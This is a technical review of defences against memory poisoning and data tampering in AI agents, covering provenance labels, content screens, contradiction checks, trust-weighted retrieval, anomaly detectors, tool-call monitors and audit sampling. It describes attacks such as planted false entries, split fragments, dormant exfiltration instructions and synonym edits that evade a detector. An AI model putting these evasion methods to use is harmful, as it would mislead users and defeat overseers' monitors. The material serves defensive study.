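| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Visible labels were nearly enough to keep four of the models from using untrusted memories. When an action depended on a detail found only in untrusted memories, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku never used them. Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 145 of 214. A company can't count on the next version of its model to treat labels as the current one does, so enforcing the labels is safer than only showing them to the model.

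The identical 86% figures come from the design of the test. Of the 105 requests in each run with no attacker, 15 (14%) were the first to act on a legitimate detail from outside, and each of these required one exchange with the user. The system then kept the answer as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of confirmations therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent uses, not on how many payments it makes. If 500 suppliers email new bank details in a year, the company has 500 sets of details to confirm, even if it pays each supplier every week.

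This is a crude detector because it stops every outside fact that the agent wants to act on, true or false. If five of those 500 changes were fraudulent, 99% of the alarms would be false. But the company can resolve each alarm with one phone call to the supplier.

Labels without enforcement hindered the more careful models more than enforcement did. When labels weren't enforced, the software regularly merged entries on the same topic and gave the result the lowest of their labels. A user's answer could merge with an untrusted email and become untrusted itself, so the agent would ask again. For Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones.

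Untrusted entries also expired after 20 sessions, which removed some legitimate details along with planted ones. The labels made it possible to delete everything that came from a malicious document. This clean-up removed all the planted items that the models had saved, whereas 67 to 93% remained after a clean-up without labels. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were lost too.

The attacks that still worked against Llama all succeeded because a simulated user approved one in ten false values. When that user approved half of the false values, 15% of the attacks succeeded. Real employees may approve even more once they get used to clicking through such prompts. The simulated user also knew the right answer whenever the agent asked, whereas a real user might look it up in the same fraudulent email. Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined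 attacker would probably do better against the versions that relied on the model's judgement.

### When a trusted writer is wrong

All of these methods depend on a judgement about who deserves trust, and an authorised writer can lie or make a mistake. The chain from the supplier's form to the payment is complete even if a clerk mistypes the account number, or enters a relative's account and attaches a forged form. Louck's scheme requires confirmation only for untrusted entries, so a value that the user states can trigger a payment without a second source. Zhan and colleagues define their labels by what a source may authorise, not by whether its claims are true.

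Provenance still narrows the search. It gives investigators a name, a time and a document to check, and it can help them trace the decisions that relied on a false record. Labelling a record by its original source, not by the last person who handled it, also helps. If the account number from the forged letter is labelled "unsolicited post" instead of "entered by a clerk", it stays untrusted until someone phones the supplier. That would stop the fraudster who wrote the letter, but it would not stop a clerk who records a phone call that never took place.

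## Can a false memory be recognised from its content or from the agent's behaviour?

When an authorised writer saves a false value, the entry's recorded history is accurate, so only its text or the agent's later actions could reveal the problem. Content screening works fairly well against planted instructions. A sentence telling a model to ignore its previous instructions stands out because ordinary records don't give orders to a language model. The prompts that companies used to plant recommendations in AI assistants also contained such orders. A false statement that contains no orders looks like an ordinary record. For example, an assistant's memory might say "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" when the user has 20.

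### What plain false statements can do

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the damage from such statements. It used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories, and Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. For each question, Aegis stored about 250 exchanges from past conversations and retrieved the 15 that ranked highest. A model then had to answer from those 15 alone or say it didn't know.

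For 120 of the questions, another model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact, reusing the wording of the question. These 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the memory. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries took up a fifth of the retrieved text.

The attack was more concentrated than the 1.2% figure suggests. The attacker knew the questions in advance and aimed three false entries at each one. An attacker who had to guess the questions would do less damage, although it is easy to guess that a purchasing agent will look up a supplier's account number. The attack was weak in other respects, because the model wrote each set of false entries in one pass and nobody refined them to rank higher or get past the screen.

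Before storing each entry, Aegis checked its format, searched it for passwords and personal data, and applied fixed rules for injected commands. It could also use a language model to judge the text of entries from untrusted sources. It rejected none of the 360 false entries.

In a separate test, the full Aegis screen, including its language model, caught 83% of 250 attacks that hid instructions in material an agent might read. It flagged 3.5% of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks, while two rival detectors flagged 43%. Without the language model, Aegis caught 62% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of the harmless sentences. Its password search found every attack caught this way, because the attacks happened to contain strings that looked like login details, and its rules for injected commands found none. A good score against hidden instructions can therefore depend on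 incidental features that a plain false statement lacks.

### Why the text is not enough

Karunanidhi argues that a better screen of the same kind would also have failed. A screen could reject the entry about 15 playlists only if it knew the right number, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. Only Aegis's screen processed the false entries, so the claim about other screens is untested. The reasoning is convincing for private facts such as account numbers. A model may recognise a false public fact from its training, but it does so by comparing the text with outside knowledge, which Karunanidhi says a screen needs.

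In the experiment, some of that knowledge was in the same memory, in genuine conversations that contained the right answers. The screen never compared new entries with those conversations, so the result of 0 out of 360 shows the limit of judging each entry on its own. A check for contradictions with stored facts might have done better.

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a check of this kind, designed for the mistakes that agents make when they extract facts from a conversation. They imitated those mistakes by changing one detail of a true fact. Before saving a fact, the software has a language model rate five times how well the available context supports it, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and saves the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

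Half of the facts offered to the software were wrong. With short, clear passages written for the test, the software saved every correct fact, and only 1.2% of what it saved was wrong. With two collections of long conversations, 34% and 37% of what it saved was wrong. These two results look similar but involve different trade-offs:

- In one collection, the software accepted 29 of 50 correct facts and about 15 of 50 wrong ones. As a detector of wrong facts, it had a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 42%.
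- In the other, it accepted 38 of 41 correct facts and about 22 of 41 wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 46% and a false-positive rate of 7%.

At the second pair of rates, a check of the supplier table would flag about 23 of the 50 altered records and about 730 unaltered ones, so only 3% of the flagged records would be altered. Even these figures may be optimistic, because Zhang and Li had stored the correct version of every fact beforehand.

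Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tried a simpler contradiction check against deliberate attacks. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, which they ran on ten models. The check compares each new entry with trusted entries already in memory and calculates

risk = 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*

Here *a* measures how much of the wording overlaps, *s* measures mismatched details such as a different email address, and *u* indicates the presence of words such as "update" or "replace". The software rejects an entry if its risk exceeds 0.58. Suppose the memory contains a supplier's billing address, and a new entry tells the agent to replace it with another. If *a* is 0.8 and the other two values are 1, the risk is 0.91, so the software rejects the entry. When attackers put the whole falsehood in one entry, this check cut their success rate from 45% to 5%.

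A genuine change to a supplier's billing address would also score 0.91. The benchmark's main accuracy figure fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%, but it doesn't measure the effect on genuine changes, because the runs behind it contained no later updates and the software accepted the starting records without checking them. Gao and colleagues say they set their thresholds to keep about 85% of clean memories, so by that standard losing about 15% of them would be acceptable. When they rejected every update, the attackers' success rate fell to 3.7%, but the agents got only 2.2% of tasks right when the answer depended on a genuine update.

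Facts change often in ordinary use. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions concern information that the user later updated. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to find out which version is right, but not to reject the newer one automatically. If a false statement arrives first and is treated as trusted, automatic rejection will block its correction.

### Ranking memories by source

If false entries get into the memory, the software can still try to keep them out of the agent's context window. Aegis does this by giving entries from trusted sources a higher rank. It first converts the question and each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The more alike two embeddings are, the closer their similarity is to 1. Each entry's score is then

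score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms

The trust score is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted material. Aegis originally used weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. Karunanidhi later tried 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust.

The false entries scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence because they copied the wording of the questions. The table shows the effect in an invented case where the genuine entry has a similarity of 0.50 and the other terms are equal.

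| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score, original weights | Score, raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, from a trusted source | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False, from an untrusted source | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True, from an untrusted source, perfect match | 1.00 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

With the original weights, the false entry beats the true one. Trust can make up for a difference in similarity of at most

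0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

which is well short of 0.32. The experiment agreed with this arithmetic. Accuracy was 32% with source ranking and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The raised weight increases the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45, or about 0.544, so the true entry ranks above the false one. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, still far below the original 85%. But as the last row of the table shows, an untrusted entry that matches the question perfectly now ranks below a trusted entry that is only half as relevant. The 250 entries from related conversations nearly always include enough trusted ones to fill all 15 places.

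Karunanidhi measured this effect with two more versions of the memory. In one, about 19% of the entries were harmless but labelled untrusted, alongside the 360 false entries. Raising the weight increased accuracy from 32% to 70%. This is a best case because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so excluding untrusted entries removed distractions as well as falsehoods.

The other version had no false entries, but the evidence that answered each question came from an untrusted source. Without source ranking, accuracy was 86%. With the raised weight it was 4%, because none of the necessary evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model usually responded with "I don't know", which is safer than a confident wrong answer. Few real systems would get all their evidence from untrusted sources, but Karunanidhi's arithmetic implies that the loss is proportional,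 so an agent that got 10% of its evidence from such sources would lose about 10% of its answers. Source ranking also hides untrusted details without notifying the user, whereas Motwani's system asked the user to confirm them.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested this. Such a limit would keep some untrusted evidence available, but it would not separate true entries from false ones. The attack needed only three of the 15 places, and even if untrusted material were allowed just one, a false entry that copied the question would probably fill it. All of these results also assume that the source labels are correct, but an attacker may be able to get a false statement labelled as trusted.

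### Looking for unusual entries

A false memory can mislead an agent only if the agent retrieves it, so attackers try to write entries that closely match likely questions. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, treats that closeness as a warning sign. The method has three steps:

1. The software compares a new entry with recent questions. The entry's score is the average of two numbers: its highest similarity to any one question, and its mean similarity to all of them.
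2. It calculates the same score for a sample of harmless entries, 50 in the experiments, and finds their mean and standard deviation.
3. It rejects the new entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

For example, if harmless entries have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the software rejects anything above 0.40.

Gowda tested the detector MEMSAD on three published attacks against a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries. MEMSAD caught 40% of the false entries from the first attack, 20% from the second and none from the third. The third attack relies on a trigger phrase that also appears in later questions. When Gowda calibrated MEMSAD with questions containing the trigger, it caught all of these entries, but a defender may not know the trigger. The detection rate for the first attack also varied from 40% to 100%, depending on the number of planted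 entries and the calibration.

MEMSAD raised no false alarms, and its actual false-positive rate was probably below 0.4%, which is very good compared with the other methods here. Even at 0.4%, checking 10,000 entries would produce about 40 false alarms. If 50 of those entries were false and the detector caught 20 to 40% of them, it would also raise 10 to 20 correct alarms.

The paper also reports that a combination of other defences achieved perfect detection of all three attacks with no false alarms. The main one is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the software adds to the wording of every legitimate entry so that it can reject entries that lack the pattern. This checks an entry's origin more than its content. It works only if the defender controls how entries reach the memory, and it fails without warning when the agent's automatic saving bypasses that control.

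Gowda proves that an attacker who gradually shifts an entry's embedding to make it less suspicious also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. The proof applies strictly to a simpler score that uses only the closest question, and more loosely to the combined score. But attackers change an entry's words rather than editing its embedding directly, and replacing four or five words with synonyms got 80 to 100% of the false entries past the detector without making the agent retrieve them less often. A second version of MEMSAD that also compared spelling patterns restored only part of the lost detection.

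The more basic limitation is that MEMSAD measures how close an entry is to a question, and true entries can be close too. If an intruder changes one digit of an account number in an existing record, the rest of the wording stays the same, so the record's score should hardly change.

### Harmless statements that mislead together

An attacker can also split a falsehood across several entries. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an attacker mentions in three separate conversations that a company has two systems for deploying software, that the newer one is faster, and that its web address is one the attacker in fact owns. Each statement looks harmless by itself, but an agent that retrieves all three may conclude that it should send the company's software to that address.

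The contradiction check can miss such fragments. If the last statement shares few words with the stored entries (*a* = 0.2) and contains a mismatched address but no word such as "replace", its risk is 0.09 + 0.35 = 0.44. This is below the cut-off of 0.58, so the software saves the statement.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over the models and memory systems in the study. A dormant entry, such as an instruction to copy each month-end financial report to an outside address, takes effect only in certain circumstances.

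| Defence | One false entry | Fragments | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check for contradictions | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Filter for unfamiliar words and details | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Lower rank for less trusted sources | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| All three defences | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The filter for unfamiliar content did little against single false entries, perhaps because an entry that overwrites a known fact reuses most of that fact's words. Source ranking had almost no effect on single entries. Both defences did better against fragments. This may be because the agent must retrieve all the fragments at once, and in this study it saw only three entries per question, so removing or demoting one fragment can break the attack. Under the defences that screened new entries, 39% of the fragment attacks got every fragment into the memory but not every fragment into the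 agent's context window. When all the fragments did reach the context window together, 84% of the attacks succeeded.

It would therefore make sense to check the retrieved entries together just before the agent uses them. Gao and colleagues recommend defences that take this context into account, but none of those they tested examines the retrieved entries together. Even such a check would need some way to establish that the web address was wrong.

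### Watching what the agent does

Other researchers look for signs of a false memory in its effect on the agent. *FAME*, a method described in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), uses a model's internal activity to estimate what a memory leads the model to believe. It then changes the question, for instance to one about driving in the UK, and measures how the estimated belief changes. Some changes are a sign that the model is relying on a false memory rather than adapting sensibly to the new question. The method could help when a memory conflicts with the model's general knowledge or no longer fits the situation, but it seems less promising for private details such as account numbers.

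Monitoring tool calls is easier, because most agent software already logs them. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that had access to the names, order and timing of an agent's tool calls, but not their contents. In the main attack, a planted document led the agent to save a false rule about where to send emails. In a later session, the agent followed the rule and emailed information to the attacker. Because the attacks ended in data theft, the study is relevant to quiet tampering only for what it shows about the limits of logs.

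The warning pattern was a memory lookup followed by an outgoing email. If the attacker's address exists only in the memory, and the agent can read the memory only by calling a tool, the agent has to make that call before it can email the address. Leong found that the lookup came first in all 289 successful attacks in the relevant tests, some of which involved shared documents instead of emails.

Many systems, however, retrieve memories automatically and paste them into the context window, so the agent never calls a memory tool. Leong compared the two designs using GPT-4.1. The monitor flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent looked up the memory itself, and none of the 57 successful attacks when software supplied it. Operators can close this gap by logging automatic retrievals too, which current monitoring standards allow.

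Better logging doesn't solve the other problem, which is that honest agents also look things up before they send emails. Leong ran 13 models through 4,160 sessions without any attack. The monitor flagged 25% of the sessions in which the lookup was optional and 58% of those in which it was compulsory. Its sensitivity was 98%. If 1% of all sessions were attacks, then even at the lower false-positive rate its positive predictive value would be

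(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0385

At most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct, with about 25 false alarms for every correct one. At the higher false-positive rate, the figure would be 1.7%. Leong tested only one alarm threshold, so a different threshold might do somewhat better.

The pattern also appeared when attacks failed. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed it in all 20 of their attack sessions, but neither sent anything to the attacker. Leong then tried raising an alarm only when the agent had looked something up and the email was going outside the company. This still flagged 58 of 129 honest emails to people such as clients and auditors. An earlier version of the paper recommended using the monitor as a first filter before checking the recipient, but Leong withdrew that advice.

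The order of tool calls is even less informative for the purchasing agent, which looks up a supplier and pays an invoice in the same way whether the account number is right or wrong. A more useful log would record which entry the agent read and which account it paid, so that someone could compare the account number with a separate source.

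## Which cross-checks expose a wrong value?

A cross-check compares a value with something that should agree with it, such as another figure in the same table, a second copy, a repeated calculation or a source document. It works no matter who entered the value or how ordinary its wording looks, provided the intruder couldn't also change what the value is compared with.

### Relations inside the records

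Most companies already rely on several kinds of invariant, a relation that correct records must satisfy:

- Totals: the lines of an invoice add up to the amount due.
- Double-entry accounts: bookkeepers enter every transaction once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two columns have equal sums.
- Ranges: a credit limit can't be negative, and the price of copper pipe shouldn't be ten times last year's.
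- Links between tables: every payment refers to a supplier that exists, and every approved price to a contract still in force.

A program can run all of these checks on 10,000 records in seconds. The exact relations raise few false alarms, because correct records satisfy them by definition. Ranges are a matter of judgement, and a price that is 3% too high fits inside any range wide enough for normal business.

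Account numbers are harder to test because there is no total to check them against. Many contain check digits that catch typing errors, but the intruder's account is real, so its check digits are valid. Two suppliers seldom share a bank account, so searching for duplicates may help. If the intruder redirected 30 suppliers' payments to a single account, the search would find all 30, along with a few sister companies that legitimately share an account. It would miss the changes if the intruder used 30 different accounts.

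Totals have a similar weakness. Suppose three records show what the company spent on copper pipe last month: $30,000 with supplier A, $20,000 with supplier B, and $50,000 altogether. If an intruder changes A's figure to $36,000, the parts add up to $56,000 and the check fails, although it doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong. The check passes if the intruder also raises the total to $56,000 or lowers B's figure to $14,000. Only one equation links the three figures, so anyone who can change two of them can satisfy it.

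### The residual test in power grids

Research on electricity grids gives the general form of this problem. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it works out the condition of the grid from a surplus of meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard linear model:

z = Hx + e

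- z is the list of *m* meter readings.
- x is the grid's state, a list of *n* unknown quantities such as the voltage angles at its connection points. There are at least as many readings as unknowns.
- H is a grid of numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. It converts a state into the readings that this state should produce, and it depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines.
- e is the list of meter errors.

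Software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings z, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then calculates Hx̂, the readings that this state would produce. The difference z − Hx̂ is the residual. If the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers choose the threshold to allow for ordinary meter errors.

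The copper-pipe figures fit the same model. The unknowns are the true spending with A and B, and the three readings are A, B and their sum. The table shows the test with all readings weighted equally and amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Readings (A, B, total) | Best estimate of A and B | Readings implied by the estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20 | 30, 20, 50 | 0, 0, 0 |
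| 36, 20, 50 | 34, 18 | 34, 18, 52 | 2, 2, −2 |
| 36, 20, 56 | 36, 20 | 36, 20, 56 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row the residual has a length of about 3.5, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were lower than that. The third row is a false data injection attack. The attacker first chooses c, the error to introduce into the estimate, which here is 6 for A and 0 for B. The attacker then adds a = Hc to the readings, which here means adding 6, 0 and 6. The best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

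(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. A better statistical test on the residual wouldn't help, because the false readings are exactly what a sound grid in a different state would produce.

Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct such an attack. With the copper-pipe figures, *m* − *n* is 1, so two readings are enough. An attacker often needs far fewer than *m* − *n* meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, compromising 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

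The attack is harder in practice than in theory. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally known only to the control centre. Many of the meters are behind locked gates, and Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators might notice something odd. However, in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found the same limit in the full nonlinear model of a grid and showed that an attacker could learn from historical data to produce consistent readings, without a detailed model of the particular grid.

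The remedy is to protect some readings from the attacker. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set contains just enough readings to determine the whole state. In the copper-pipe example, any two of the three figures would be enough. If the attacker can't change B or the total, any change to A breaks the sum, but if only B is protected, the attacker can change A and the total by the same amount and the sum still holds. The paper also considers measuring some of the unknown quantities independently.

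Full protection therefore requires as many protected readings as there are unknowns. For a grid, that can be a modest share of the meters, because physical laws relate the readings to one another. The supplier table has almost no such relationships. Each of its 10,000 account numbers is a separate unknown, so protecting them all requires a second, independent copy of each.

### Comparing two copies

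Reconciliation compares the current records with that old copy. A program matches records by supplier number and lists those found only in the current set, those found only in the old copy, and those whose contents differ. It has to check in both directions, because only looking up each current record in the old copy would miss deletions.

No single outside source covers a whole supplier record. The bank's payment history can confirm an account number but not an approved price, which has to come from the signed contract or the supplier. The history also has no entry for a supplier the company has never paid. A copy that updates from the main table every night is of little use, because by morning it contains the same 50 alterations.

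The comparison of agents' records with an outside log, described earlier, shows how much a second copy can help in finding alterations. Dai and colleagues tested their rules on 115 altered records that they had not used to write them, and found 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changes and 38 of 43 additions. Twenty volunteers checked another set of 115 without a second copy, with three people reviewing each record. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

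Dai and colleagues also tested whether the program could detect mismatches by comparing 199 sound records with logs from the wrong runs. It flagged every one. A reconciliation program may report no differences because there are none or because it matched the wrong columns. Running it on a deliberately wrong file is an easy way to find out which.

Most of the differences that a reconciliation finds between two copies of a record will be harmless, such as a new account number for a supplier that changed banks last week. Somebody has to resolve each difference using a source other than the two copies. If a clerk instead overwrites the older value with the newer one, and the newer one is an intruder's account number, the reconciliation will spread it to the second copy.

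### Calculating again elsewhere

Repeating a calculation on a separate system can reveal faulty processing but not altered inputs. Two computers that add up the same altered prices will produce the same wrong total. The second system also has to be out of the attacker's reach, as fast16's spread to neighbouring machines showed. Preferably, it should run different software so that one bug can't affect both results.

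An AI agent's work is harder to repeat than a sum. Zhang (2026) gives several reasons in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*. The agent may have used an outside service that can't replay the request, or the data may have changed with no copy kept of the earlier version. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. Zhang cites an experiment in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. So although a mismatch between two sums of the same column is strong evidence that something is wrong, a mismatch between two runs of an agent is only weak evidence of tampering.

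Zhang recommends that the database save each answer with the facts needed to check it later, including the version of the data used and whether the result was complete. In Zhang's example, a query matches 343 accounts but returns only the first 100. If the database also reports the total, a simple program can reject a claim that there are 100 accounts and confirm a claim of 343. It can't confirm that none of the accounts is in Ohio, because 243 rows are missing. Saving these facts would address a weakness of the fabrication experiments, in which comparing totals with the tool's output failed to catch those calculated from half the rows.

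Adding a check helps only if it catches altered records that the other checks miss. Two checks that each miss 10% of altered records will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same records. Zhang warns that language models from different companies make correlated errors, so having a second model review the first adds less than the second model's accuracy suggests. Having the same agent look again at the same altered data adds even less.

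### Planted control records

A company can also plant records with known values in the table. It might add a thousand imaginary suppliers, keep a copy of their records elsewhere, and regularly compare the two. Nobody has a legitimate reason to change or delete an imaginary supplier, so almost any difference is a genuine alarm. Few other methods have such a high share of genuine alarms.

*Integrity Auditing of Outsourced Data* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2007) describes a scheme of this kind for companies that store their data with an outside provider. The company adds fake rows to the real ones and encrypts them all. When the provider answers a query, the company counts the fake rows in the answer. If there are fewer than there should be, the provider has left something out. To save space, the company can generate the fake rows from a secret formula and store only the formula.

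A provider that deletes rows without knowing which are fake may hit one by accident. The chance that *m* deletions all escape is

N/(N + K) × (N − 1)/(N + K − 1) × … , with one factor for each deletion

For the supplier table, where *N* is 10,000, this gives the following chances of escape.

| Control records added | One deletion | 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 61% |
| 500 | 95% | 9% |
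| 1,000 | 91% | 0.8% |

The method catches widespread deletion well but often misses the deletion of a single record. It is also weaker for an individual query, because only a few control records will match any one request. If the agent asks for copper-pipe suppliers and the answer should contain eight real suppliers and one imaginary supplier planted as a control, a provider that drops one at random will be caught one time in nine.

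This only works if the intruder can't tell fake records from real ones. Xie and colleagues ensure this by encrypting the records. Each row carries a hash of its contents, and the customer adds 1 to the hash if the row is fake. The provider can't detect that change without reading the encrypted contents. The hash also exposes any row whose contents have changed, so their fake rows only need to catch omissions.

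Control records would work less well in the purchasing agent's table. An intruder who has taken over the agent's account can read the records, and an imaginary supplier with no orders or invoices would stand out. The 50 edits were also probably not random. Someone who wants to steal money will choose suppliers that the company pays often, so control records are more likely to expose a program that raises every price by 3% than a person who picks targets. The company must also stop the agent from ordering from imaginary suppliers, and the software that does this needs a list of them, which the intruder could use to avoid editing their records.

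### Random checks against source documents

An employee can pick records at random and compare each with its source, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number from an old contract. The employee doesn't need to know how the intruder works, and the check covers account numbers as well as prices.

With 50 of 10,000 records altered, a random check has a 0.5% chance of finding one. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is roughly 0.995 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 598 checks. The exact number is slightly lower, 581, because no record is checked twice, so each sound record found makes the remaining ones more likely to be altered.

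Election auditors face the same problem when they recount a sample of precincts. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a simple estimate of the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, where *N* is the number of items and *b* the number of bad ones:

N × (1 − exp(−3/b))

For 50 altered records this gives 582. Aslam, Popa and Rivest later derived an upper bound even closer to the exact answer in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. With 10 altered records the company needs about 2,600 checks. With a single altered record it needs 9,500, because a 95% chance of including one particular record requires checking 95% of all the records.

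A random sample of 581 records will include about three of the 50 altered ones on average, leaving the other 47 in the table. The test in the first section flagged 543 records and caught 45 of the 50, so it finds far more of them for about the same number of phone calls. Random checks are more useful for discovering that there is a problem at all, after which the company can justify a full search. If all 581 records are sound, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 50 are altered, but it can't conclude that none are.

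These figures hold only if the employee recognises every altered record in the sample and the intruder can't predict which records will be checked. If the employee overlooks one in five altered records, the company needs about 730 checks instead of 581. An intruder who sees the list in advance can restore the true values for a day, so the company should draw the sample only when it is ready to check it.

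### Checking where an error would cost most

Uniform sampling is as likely to check a supplier that receives $4,000 a year as one that receives $600,000. A thief who changes one account number will choose a large supplier, and 581 uniform checks have only a 5.8% chance of including that supplier.

A better rule, also from election auditing, is to check each record with probability

1 − exp(−v/w)

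where *v* is the amount at risk through that record and *w* is a constant that the company chooses. The chance of skipping one altered record is exp(−v/w). The chance of skipping several is the product of these, which depends only on the total amount at risk. The intruder therefore gains nothing by spreading the same theft over many small suppliers or concentrating it on one large one.

Suppose the company pays $60 million a year to 100 large suppliers and $40 million to the other 9,900. It wants a 95% chance of noticing any set of alterations that puts $600,000 or more at risk. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, it sets *w* to a third of that amount, $200,000. Each large supplier then has a 95% chance of being checked and each small one a 2% chance, so the company checks about 95 large suppliers and 198 small ones, or 293 in total. This takes half as many checks as the uniform sample and is 16 times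 as likely to catch the single large theft.

The amount at risk depends on the field as well as the supplier. A false account number can divert the whole payment, while a price that is 3% too high costs 3% of it, so account numbers deserve most of the checks. Past payments can understate the amount at risk, because an intruder could raise a small supplier's credit limit and then place a large order. The company's figures should come from outside the supplier table, such as from bank statements, because otherwise the intruder can make a supplier look unimportant and lower the chance of a check.

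### A guard that withholds suspect results

Software can also test invariants each time an agent calls a tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a guard of this kind, called SilentGuard. It was built for ordinary software faults, such as when an API, the interface through which one program requests data from another, ignores part of a request but reports success. Such faults are common. In a test of 15 public research databases, 10 ignored a plausibly misspelt filter and returned the count of all their records. One of them, ChEMBL, reported 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225.

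SilentGuard tests a count by sending extra queries. Suppose the agent requests the number of approved copper suppliers, and the API returns 25. The guard then requests the number that are not approved and the total number of copper suppliers. If the results are 15 and 40, the counts are consistent. An API that ignores the word "approved" would return 40 each time, and the check would fail because 40 + 40 is not 40. The check could also fail without any fault if some suppliers' approval status is blank or the table changes between queries. To test a list, the guard confirms that every record meets the conditions, that none appears twice, and that the length matches the reported total.

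If a result fails the check, the guard repeats the request once. If it fails again, the guard withholds the result, and the agent has to find another route or say that it can't determine the answer. In tests with seven openly available models and the kinds of fault the guard was designed for, withholding results cut wrong counts from 74.0% of runs to 1.7%. When the same check only triggered a warning, 70.1% of runs still gave wrong counts, because the agents mostly reported the suspect number anyway. This strongly supports letting software outside the agent hold a doubtful payment.

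The drawback is that the guard mostly prevents answers instead of correcting them. This is clearest in the tests where agents had to list matching records. The table gives the share of runs with a fault that ended in each result. In the remaining runs, the agent gave no list.

| Type of fault | Wrong lists, no guard | Wrong lists, guard | Correct lists, no guard | Correct lists, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
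| Expected when designing the guard | 49.3% | 9.1% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| New | 37.8% | 11.5% | 56.7% | 7.1% |

On the expected faults, the guard prevented 40 wrong lists per 100 runs and lost 23 correct ones, a trade-off most users would accept. On the new faults, it prevented 26 wrong lists and lost 50 correct ones. Some of the new faults probably left enough information for an unguarded agent to recover the right list, for example by removing duplicates, but the guard only detected that the result broke a rule.

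For the new faults, the guard is therefore worth having only if a wrong list does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a correct list does good. Users also have less reason to trust the lists that get through. Under new faults, 62% of the lists that agents gave with the guard were wrong, compared with 40% without it, because the guard removed a larger share of the correct lists than of the wrong ones. On tasks with no fault, however, agents gave the correct list 85% of the time with the guard and 81% without it.

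Dip and colleagues also tested a version that repairs a faulty list by deleting the records that don't meet the conditions. On new faults, it returned a correct list 37.5% of the time and a wrong one 16.9% of the time, which is a better trade-off unless wrong lists are very harmful. Repairing counts was riskier. In a test on new faults without a language model, 49 repaired counts were wrong but marked as verified, so users would have had no reason to doubt them.

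Neither version can reveal a record that the API never returned, and the count check can't detect an API that gives false but consistent answers to all three queries. An attack of the form a = Hc exploits the same gap in a power grid. If an intruder changed an account number in the supplier table, the altered record would pass all of these tests because it would still meet every condition in the agent's request.

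Dip and colleagues got a much better result when the check could identify the fault. They gave agents instructions for nine real databases, and one filter name in the instructions was slightly wrong. Rejecting any request with an undocumented filter name cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent could usually look up the right name and try again. An error message that identifies the broken rule is therefore more useful than a refusal with no explanation.

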